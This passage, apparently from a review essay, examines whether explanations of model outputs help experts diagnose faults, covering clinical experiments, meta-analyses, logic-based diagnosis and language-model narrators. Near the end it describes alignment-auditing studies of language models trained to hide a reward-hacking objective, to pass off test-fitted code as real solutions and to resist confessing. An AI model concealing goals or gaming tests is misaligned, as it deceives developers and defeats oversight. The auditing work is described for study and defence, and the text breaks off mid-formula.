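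There is good evidence that physicians' prescriptions do not depend only on their probability estimates. *Risk assessment and antibiotic prescribing decisions in children* asked British general practitioners about fictional children with coughs. The doctors often underestimated the risk that a child would get worse, compared with a statistical rule, yet 78% of their prescriptions were unnecessary even by their own risk estimates. The paper also cites an experiment in which patients' expectations led to more prescriptions without changing doctors' estimates of the probability of bacterial infection. These findings are compatible with fuzzy-trace theory, but pressure from patients could explain some of them equally well. The doctors' stated estimates may also have differed from their intuitive sense of the risk.

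Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, tested whether stating the gist of a system's output helps people make decisions. They asked 205 online workers to use a tool that detects coordinated misinformation campaigns. The tool might report that the most active 10% of accounts were responsible for 52.37% of an article's shares. The gist is that this is "suspiciously high". Participants who received the gist identified possible campaigns better than those who had only the exact figures. However, "suspiciously high" also indicates how the figure compares with normal traffic, so some of the benefit may have come from this extra information. The participants were also not experts diagnosing a device or a patient.

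The heating example shows why an expert's gist may differ from a beginner's. The simplest reading of "valve, 74%" is "it's the valve", which is wrong. An experienced technician would notice that the valve has reached its limit and might instead think "the room isn't getting enough heat", which is just as simple but doesn't rule out the water supply. Broniatowski gives a similar example from machine learning, in which a beginner comparing several models may be impressed by one with perfect precision, while an experienced modeller may find the score too good to be true and look for a mistake. Designers who want to give users the gist therefore have to decide whose gist to give. "Check the valve" would be short and clear, but it would make the technician's mistake more likely.

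### Three kinds of user

The same explanation can also serve different purposes. Sipple and Youssef distinguish three kinds of expert by their knowledge, goals and possible actions. Besides *technicus*, who diagnoses and corrects known kinds of problem, there are two others:

- *Physicus* wants to discover how something works, like an astronomer or a climate scientist, and may have no way to change it.
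- *Secularus* knows the least about the system and wants to make a personal decision, like someone who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella.

Each type may focus on either the system or the model. After the hot-water failure, a *technicus* responsible for the building would repair the water supply, while one responsible for the detector might add a water-temperature sensor to its inputs. An engineer acting as *physicus* could study how a whole building behaves as its heating fails, and an office worker acting as *secularus* could move to a warmer room.

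An expert can switch between these roles during a single job. According to Sipple and Youssef, *technicus* does best when the system is well understood and mostly static, because treatments that worked before will work again. If a device fails in a way nobody has seen, the technician has to investigate like a *physicus* before choosing a repair, as a physician must with a puzzling patient.

Sipple and Youssef say interpretation matters for three kinds of user, but their interpretation function fits only the *technicus*, because it returns conditions the expert already knows. A *physicus* may be looking for a condition that nobody knows yet, and a *secularus* may want a decision rather than a diagnosis.

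### A fuller interpretation function

The larger problem is that the function I takes only the attribution as its input. If a water failure and a sensor failure produce the same attribution, the function must return the same set of conditions for both. That set can include both faults, but the function cannot distinguish them, even if the technician has just measured the water temperature.

A function closer to what Sipple and Youssef describe in their prose would be

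I(X, X′, F, b, s, K, g) = (π, a).

Its inputs are:

- X, the observations up to now, so that the expert can see which readings changed first;
- X′, the normal observations used for comparison;
- F, the detector's scores;
- b, the attributions over the same period;
- s, the context, such as the weather, recent repairs and the state of neighbouring devices;
- K, the expert's knowledge, including the known conditions and the findings each would produce;
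- g, the expert's goal and the actions available.

The output π gives a probability for each known condition and for "something else". The output a is the next step, which may be another check, a repair or a decision to wait. After a check, the expert adds the result to s and applies the function again. In the heating example, the technician would apply it after seeing the attribution, again after finding that the air is cool, and again after looking at the neighbours. The original I is a special case in which the expert ignores everything except b and what is already known about the conditions, and lists the conditions whose probability is high enough.

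This version describes diagnosis better, but it is harder to use in a proof. Sipple and Youssef's definition of equivalent attributions, for example, assumes that the diagnosis depends on nothing else. With the fuller function, the diagnosis could change from one expert to another, or when an expert gets new information from the boiler room.

It also makes the attribution seem less necessary. The observations and baselines are now inputs, so an ideal expert would gain nothing from b, just as Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation. A real technician would still benefit from b, because it suggests where to start. At 11:54 it would have saved the technician from inspecting the damper, but also drawn attention to a valve that was working.

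## Whether explanations improve experts' diagnoses

Only experiments can show whether explanations help experts on balance. Nearly all the experiments so far involve physicians, who see a model's prediction and sometimes an explanation of it.

To find out whether an explanation improves experts' diagnoses, researchers have to compare the experts' accuracy when they see only a model's prediction with their accuracy when they also see the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the heatmap added 0.8, which was not statistically significant.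 Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit "explainable AI" with all 6 points.

Many studies don't test whether experts diagnose better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But a tumour detector's heatmap also shows where the detector found a tumour, so the radiologists may have benefited from the prediction rather than the explanation. Seeing each image a second time may also have helped.

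Another shortcut is to test explanations only on cases where the model is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this to keep its pilot study short, and acknowledges the limitation. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will improve their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

### Melanoma

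Two experiments with dermatologists have compared predictions accompanied by explanations with predictions alone. In one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that explains its diagnoses using the visual features dermatologists use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. The explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Their diagnoses were slightly more accurate than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant.

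The group then improved the classifier and ran a new experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Each of 76 dermatologists first diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the classifier's prediction. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images in the same order, this time with the prediction, the feature behind it and an outline of where the feature was. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% (95% confidence interval 77.0 to 82.6) to 82.7% (80.3 to 85.0).

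This difference of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant (P = 0.013) but small, equal to a little less than half an image per dermatologist out of 16. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who took part on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

The main weakness is that everyone saw the explanations second, so practice with the task could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that physicians are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before, which makes memory a less likely cause but doesn't rule out practice. They could have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations by having half the dermatologists start with the explanations.

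The dermatologists may also have done better by following the classifier more often. In the cases with usable eye-tracking data, they disagreed with it 14.5% of the time without explanations and 12.6% with them. The classifier was 86.5% accurate on its own test images, which was higher than the dermatologists' average, so agreeing with it more often would tend to help them even if they got no better at noticing its mistakes.

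The benefit did not depend on the dermatologists' experience. Eye tracking showed that they looked at more points on the screen when there was an explanation (an average of 16.7 against 14.2 when they agreed with the classifier, and 22.7 against 19.6 when they disagreed). They may have been thinking more deeply, or there may just have been more on the screen to look at. Doctors had considered all the lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, whereas most of the moles in a clinic are clearly harmless.

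### Written explanations for radiologists

A larger effect comes from an experiment with text. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images:

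| Output from GPT-4 | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

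The most important comparison is between the first and last rows. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw little more than the diagnosis, or about one and a half more correct diagnoses in every 20 cases.

The two groups did not receive the same diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its answers. It diagnosed 16 cases correctly instead of 15. One extra correct diagnosis could by itself raise a group's accuracy by almost 5 points, if nearly everyone accepted it and would otherwise have missed the case.

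Spitzer and colleagues tried to address this problem in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the group that saw the reasoning still did better. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that the second analysis discards cases where GPT-4's help could have made the most difference. An experiment that kept the diagnosis fixed and varied only the text around it could settle the question.

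Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped physicians catch its errors. Their data support this only in comparison with seeing a list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still adopted that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Those who saw the reasoning adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, similar to the 25% to 31% among those who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning may have helped more by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which they did 91% to 94% of the time with it and 81% to 90% without it.

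The list did poorly even though physicians are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of conditions that are not on it. GPT-4 was already old when they published, and newer systems may have quite different error rates.

### When the model is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect experts from a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and test results of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

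The clinicians read two cases without AI and then six with it. In three of the six, the model was reasonably accurate. In the other three, Jabbour and colleagues used models that they had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and half also saw heatmaps. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. With AI, it changed as follows:

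| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps made little difference in either row. With the standard model, they added 1.5 points, and the two intervals overlap heavily. With the biased models, they recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which is consistent with anything from a small harm to the recovery of nearly two-thirds of the loss.

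A 2022 experiment with 220 American physicians compared two kinds of explanation for advice about chest X-rays. One group saw boxes around the important parts of the image. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. When the advice was correct, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with typical images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boxes led physicians to agree with the advice more quickly whether or not it was right. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment could not test whether either kind was better than none.

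*Proto-Caps* reports a smaller study that did include cases with only the model's prediction. Six radiologists assessed lung nodules with a model's prediction of malignancy, which in some cases came with scores for the nodule's visual attributes, or with both scores and typical examples. The explanations increased accuracy when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists reported that the explanations matched their own criteria and were useful.

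A simple calculation shows how an explanation like this can improve the average. Suppose it raises accuracy by a points when the model is right and lowers it by b points when the model is wrong, and let q be the proportion of cases in which the model is right. The average change is

q × a − (1 − q) × b.

If a and b are both 10 points and the model is right 90% of the time, physicians' average accuracy improves by 8 points. But their accuracy falls by 10 points when the model is wrong, which is when they are the last check on it. In the strep throat study, q was 1, so the second half of the formula could not affect the result. Researchers therefore need to report physicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, and to include enough wrong predictions to measure b.

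### Reviews of many experiments

Of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 34 explicitly measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. Twenty-three of these reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found harm. The baseline in these studies could be either a prediction without an explanation or no AI at all, so the count mixes the benefit of explanations with the benefit of predictions, as does the neurosurgeons' 6-point gain.

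The studies are also mostly small. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. To see why size matters, suppose that accuracy is p₁ with a prediction alone and p₂ with an explanation as well, and that different experts see the two versions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

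n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent diagnoses. If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 76.5%, a gain of the size Jabbour and colleagues observed with their standard model, n is almost 13,000. An experiment in which the same experts try both versions needs fewer, but a handful of radiologists could detect only a very large effect.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring whether explanations improve their diagnoses. Of the 22 studies that explicitly assessed practical usefulness, 20 had positive results. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

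*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest quantitative evidence. It collects 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, all published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many of the effect sizes come from different conditions within one experiment, so when Guo and colleagues describe this as a meta-analysis of "370 studies", they make the literature seem about five times as large as it is.

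Vaccaro and colleagues express each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

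This last finding is weaker evidence than the same result from a randomized trial. Nearly half of the effect sizes come from conditions with explanations, but those experiments may also have used harder tasks or different models. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. Results varied so much between experiments that explanations could help in some settings and harm in others without changing the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations, which is reasonable advice for someone looking for a general remedy. However, the finding does not show that a particular explanation will fail to help a particular group of experts.

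Other results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest why expertise matters. Where people alone were better than AI, combining the two improved performance (g = 0.46), but where AI was better, adding people reduced it (g = −0.54). Their example is an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. In classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when to ignore the AI. This fits Sipple and Youssef's view that an explanation needs an expert, although the experiment concerned AI advice in general.

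Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found one condition under which explanations seemed to help. In most of the experiments, participants made about 30 judgments in a single session and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. For conditions with explanations, Berger and colleagues compared the human–AI combination with the better of the two alone:

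| Explanations with | Effect sizes | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on each answer | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanation. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out, case by case, how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since a physician who learns that the model was wrong about five patients with red patches near the ribs has a reason to distrust it on the sixth. But the estimate with feedback is uncertain. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in some other way that made the combination work better.

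### Where the help is lost

Experimenters usually record the final diagnosis but not how the expert reached it, so they can seldom tell at what point an explanation failed, although some results offer clues.

Measuring diagnoses will not detect an unfaithful explanation. In the experiment with 220 physicians, the boxes changed physicians' decisions even though there was no model, and radiologists had prepared the advice and drawn the boxes to imitate a realistic AI. GPT-4's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its diagnosis, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found such explanations unfaithful.

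Misreading explanations seems to be common, even among specialists. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ophthalmologists understood some of six types of output better than others and often misjudged how well they had understood. In another study, of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, adding detail made the explanations harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, while trust stayed the same. Lay readers of heatmaps show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

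In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, physicians may have lacked the knowledge about the model that they needed to interpret its explanations. Some heatmaps for the biased models highlighted areas of low bone density. Any hospital physician knows that old people have thinner bones, but to recognize the bias, physicians also had to realize that a network can infer age from an X-ray and that this one was using age as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Jabbour remarked that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it communicates. A written warning that the model predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80 would have given physicians the missing knowledge directly.

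Over-reliance is harder to identify than it sounds. In one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues describe, clinicians went along with 86% of deliberately wrong classifications. Some of them may have had no means of telling that the classification was wrong, in which case following a model that is usually right was sensible. The stronger evidence of over-reliance is a clinician who would have been right alone and changes to the model's wrong answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers need each clinician's diagnosis before and after the advice:

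over-reliance = (right before, wrong after) / (right before),

counting only the cases in which the model was wrong. If the image and the prediction appear together, as in Chanda and colleagues' experiments with dermatologists in 2025, nobody records the first diagnosis and the rate cannot be calculated. Jabbour and colleagues' drop of 11 points does suggest over-reliance, because the same clinicians had done much better without AI, although on other patients.

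Experts can also ignore good advice. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explained predictions during real clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. No group received predictions alone, so the heatmaps may have had no effect on this result. Still, a physician who disregards a prediction has no use for an explanation of it, and a laboratory experiment in which people must look at the advice would not reveal that physicians disregard it at work.

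### Explanations as a safeguard

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" to physicians who want to know whether to trust a prediction about an individual patient. A heatmap may show where a network responded, but the physician still has to guess what it responded to, and tends to assume it was something medically sensible. They recommended that developers instead test models thoroughly on patients from different places, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

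Jabbour and colleagues later tested almost exactly this use of explanations and found no significant protection. Heatmaps, however, are arguably a weak form of explanation. Chanda and colleagues' second experiment used explanations in dermatologists' own vocabulary, and Spitzer and colleagues' experiment used explanations that gave reasons. Both were associated with better diagnoses than a prediction with little or no explanation. Ud Din and colleagues also find more consistent benefits for explanations based on examples or medical concepts than for attributions. In one study, examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

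But a higher average does not make explanations a safeguard, as the calculation with a and b shows, because a safeguard has to work when the model is wrong. Neither Chanda and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues showed that experts with an explanation rejected wrong predictions more often than experts with the prediction alone. The two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a safety benefit used explanations designed for that purpose. One deliberately made the AI's answer harder to accept, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Designing explanations for safety is therefore the most promising reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors, but two studies are too few to rely on in a hospital.

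Another reply is that explanations have other uses, such as debugging and audit. Ghassemi and her co-authors accepted this, and so do Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi. They describe explanation tools as useful for debugging but object to using them to explain black boxes to users. An engineer can make much better use of these tools than a physician at the bedside. A physician who sees one heatmap with some red near the ribs may reasonably ignore it, but an engineer who sees the same pattern in hundreds of patients over 80 can hypothesize that the model relies on age, and then check whether it predicts pneumonia too often in that group.

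That check establishes the bias, and anyone who had thought of age could have done it without a heatmap. In an audit, an explanation suggests what to test. It can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because testing a wrong idea takes the engineer only an afternoon. The same error rate would be unacceptable for deciding whether a patient has pneumonia. The engineer also needs heatmaps that change with what the model has learned, and those in the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs barely did.

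Testing a model on many patients can show that it is right about 90% of people over 80 with a cough, but not whether it is right about a particular one of them. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, which is practical dependence based on consistent and verifiable results, and they want AI to merit reliance. A physician relying on a model in this sense would know how often it is right about similar patients and weigh its prediction accordingly. On present evidence, that is a better basis for a decision about an individual patient than any of the explanations tested so far, though explanations could still suggest what to examine next.

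### Technicians and machine faults

Very few comparable experiments have been done with technicians, and Sipple and Youssef did not run one. The medical results are only a rough guide to what such an experiment would show.

Unlike the predictions in nearly all the medical experiments, an anomaly score doesn't include a diagnosis that the expert could accept, so an attribution can add more to it than a heatmap adds to a diagnosis of pneumonia. The objection that explanations cannot show that a prediction is correct also matters less, because the technician mainly uses the attribution to decide where to look. Over-reliance would take a different form, such as replacing whichever part had the highest attribution.

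Technicians may also get better feedback than physicians. A technician who replaces a valve can see the same day whether the room warms up, while a physician may never learn what happened to a patient. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, attributions should become more useful to technicians over time. The feedback could still be misleading, for instance if the hot water happened to return while the technician was replacing a working valve.

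A suitable experiment would use past alarms with known causes and randomly assign technicians to one of three screens. The first would show the score and all the readings. The second would also rank the readings by how far each was from normal, and the third would replace that ranking with the attributions. The second screen is needed because a plain ranking might help as much as Integrated Gradients. Some alarms should resemble the hot-water failure, where the part with the highest attribution is working properly. The researchers should record the final diagnosis, which part the technician checked first, and how many checks it took to find the fault. By the formula above, detecting an increase in correct diagnoses from 55% to 65% would require nearly 400 independent diagnoses per screen, and more if each technician contributes several.

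## When a machine does the interpreting

Sipple and Youssef describe interpretation as a cognitive task and assign it to an expert. They may mean that only a mind can interpret, or merely that people have usually done it. The difference matters because programs now do much of what their technician does, including naming the likely fault and choosing the next check.

### Diagnosis from a description of the system

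Programs that diagnose faults are much older than the current interest in explanation. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter showed how to diagnose faults using logic. The program takes a list of components, a description of how the system behaves when they work, and observations of the system. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component works, something has failed. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure, with everything else working, would remove the contradiction. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it would also remove the contradiction.

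Suppose a hot-water supply feeds heating units in two offices, A and B, and the valves in both units are open. The description has two rules:

- If the supply works, the water is hot.
- If the water is hot and a unit works, that unit blows warm air.

Both units are blowing cool air. The supply and unit A cannot both be working, because A's air would then be warm. The same is true of the supply and unit B. Reiter called such a group a conflict set, and he proved that the diagnoses are the minimal sets that include at least one member of every conflict set. The conflict sets here are {supply, A} and {supply, B}. The two diagnoses are therefore {supply}, because the supply is in both conflict sets, and {A, B}, because A is in one and B is in the other. {supply, A} would also remove the contradiction, but it isn't minimal, because a failed supply is enough.

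A minimal set can be unlikely. If each component fails independently on one day in 100, a failed supply is 99 times as likely as two failed units. If the supply fails on only one day in 10,000, the two diagnoses are about equally likely. Both are diagnoses under Reiter's definition in either case, and choosing between them requires failure rates or another measurement.

The program also uses only the rules it is given. If unit B had been blowing warm air, a technician would have ruled out the supply at once. The program would still have listed it as a possible cause, because neither rule includes the fact that a unit needs hot water to blow warm air. Adding that rule would leave unit A as the only diagnosis.

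Like Sipple and Youssef's interpretation function, Reiter's method returns hypotheses about what is wrong in the world, and it doesn't need an attribution. So a program can do at least this kind of interpreting. A person still supplies the knowledge of heating, but before the diagnosis instead of during it.

### Neural networks with a knowledge base

Writing a complete description of a large system takes a lot of expert time. In *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Steude (2025) tried to reduce this work for systems like the life-support equipment in the International Space Station's Columbus module, which produces thousands of signals. A neural network flags the subsystems that look abnormal, and an algorithm searches for the root cause in a simple graph of which subsystem affects which. The expert has to supply much less, but the answer is only the name of a subsystem.

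Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Multimodal Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection*, describe a more detailed system, which grew out of earlier work on car repair. Experts enter their knowledge in a graph that links each error code to the components worth checking, and each component to the others that could affect it. A diagnosis then goes as follows:

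1. The program looks up an error code and suggests components to measure.
2. A neural network classifies each sensor recording as normal or anomalous, and a heatmap marks the part of the recording that mattered most. A person inspects any component that sensors cannot assess.
3. If a component is anomalous, the program checks everything that could have affected it, and continues until it runs out of unexamined causes.
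4. It reports a fault path, a chain that starts at the probable root cause.

In the case of the working valve and the cool water, such a program could follow the link from the valve to the water supply and check the supply next, much as a good technician would. It could do this only if an expert had entered the link.

Bohne and colleagues tested the system on 4,000 artificial problems, each with 129 components. With perfect classifiers, it solved every problem. With imperfect ones, the results depended heavily on how many components were faulty and how densely they were connected:

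| Faulty components | Share of other components that could affect each one (upper limit) | Classifier accuracy | True fault paths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95–99% | 94% |
| 1% | 20% | 95–99% | 78% |
| 5% | 20% | 95–99% | 60% |
| 1% | 20% | 90–95% | 47% |
| 10% | 20% | 90–95% | 19% |

The errors accumulate because one diagnosis requires many classifications. If it takes 20 independent checks, classifiers that are 99% accurate will get all of them right 82% of the time, and classifiers that are 95% accurate only 36% of the time. Most of the mistakes in the test were false alarms, which add healthy components to the fault path and make the program check their causes too. A missed fault can be worse, because the search stops there and never reaches the fault's cause.

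The classifiers in this test were simulations that gave the right answer with a set probability. Bohne and colleagues also assumed that the user accepts every suggestion, so the table shows how the system performs when nobody challenges it. They left for later what happens when someone doubts a classification or a whole diagnosis.

### Language models as narrators

A language model brings background knowledge that nobody has had to write down as rules. One use for it is to turn attributions into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the SHAP values behind 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law-school admission. The models had to explain each decision to the person affected, using the three features with the largest contributions. A sixth language model then extracted the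 claims from each narrative so that the researchers could compare them with the SHAP values. (They checked 100 of these extractions by hand, and 94 were entirely correct.)

The table shows how often the narratives gave the right value for a feature, the right direction of its influence, and the right order of importance:

| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
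| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors of direction, the narrative presented a factor that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common kind of error a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. For instance, having one to five years of work experience helped every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that longer experience indicates commitment. When all three features favoured a student, both Mistral models sometimes added a false weakness, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

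These language models were interpreting in the ordinary sense, since they used background knowledge to make sense of numbers, but that knowledge sometimes overrode the numbers. Given the valve's 74%, such a model might well write that the valve is stuck open, which is plausible but isn't in the attribution. A technician who saw only the prose couldn't tell that the model had added this claim.

GPT-4o mini also made more errors for women than for men, correctly stating the direction of the most important feature's effect for only 37% of the women in the employment data, compared with 70% of the men. The gap arose because more of the women had one to five years of experience. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not have corrected this, because its errors depended on experience.

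Better language models make far fewer of these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3% of the favourable features, compared with more than half for the two smallest models. Software can also catch many of the errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model compares each narrative with the SHAP values and another generates revision instructions for the narrator. This works only because the correct SHAP values are already recorded. There is no such record for the claim that a valve is stuck, so someone has to inspect the valve.

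In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose systems in which language models do more than restate attributions. These systems would use domain knowledge and the user's circumstances to answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" The design principles draw on the literature and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. The nurses plausibly need this kind of help, but the first question assumes that the recommendation makes sense. The narratives about students suggest that a language model may supply a reason even when there isn't one.

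### Language models as diagnosticians

Language models can also suggest what the fault is. *OpenRCA* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 335 failures in business software, with 68 gigabytes of logs and other records. The task was to find the root cause, for example which component failed first and why. Claude 3.5, working as an agent that used tools over many steps, did best and solved about 11% of the cases. That model dates from 2024, and its successors are much better at long technical tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to what is possible now. The test is still a good example for others to follow, because it scores the diagnosis against a known cause, regardless of how convincing the reasoning sounds.

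In the best-documented recent cases, the system under diagnosis is itself a language model. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked teams of people to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring that developers use to train a model.

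This exercise is hard to repeat because people who already know the answer can no longer search for it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, therefore gave the search to AI agents, which could chat with the model, look through its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. When a separate process pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel, the rate rose to 42%. In one run, the internal evidence led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed in conversation. The tool had supplied a clue about one habit, but the agent had to form and test the hypothesis, and it still had to work out what objective would produce such a habit.

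The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, a weakness that Elstein and Schwarz described in physicians. Anthropic had also used the same exercise to develop the agents, so their success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool had another language model write many varied fragments of text for the target model to continue, which raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped with some targets, but on average they made the investigator do worse on those with the stronger training against confessing.

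Some of the cases separate what a tool supplied from what the agent concluded:

| Hidden behaviour | Evidence from the tool | What the agent made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about regulating AI | Internal features related to AI governance and criticism of government | Asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, against 1 of 16 without the tool |
| Passing off answers written to fit the test cases as real solutions | Internal features related to the format of programming contests | Asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed it |
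| Growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation | Summaries that described the rising enthusiasm | Took it for flattery, and missed it |

In the last two rows, the agent had relevant evidence but failed to turn it into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues comment that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy, while coming up with the right one is hard. Norman reached a similar conclusion about clinicians, whose early hypotheses strongly predicted whether they would diagnose correctly. So the gap between explanation and diagnosis remains even when machines do both. This is the best evidence that Sipple and Youssef's distinction describes two tasks and not only two kinds of worker.

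A later tool goes further towards doing the reader's work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in prose, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If h is the list of numbers that records the activity and ĥ is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

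‖h − ĥ‖²,

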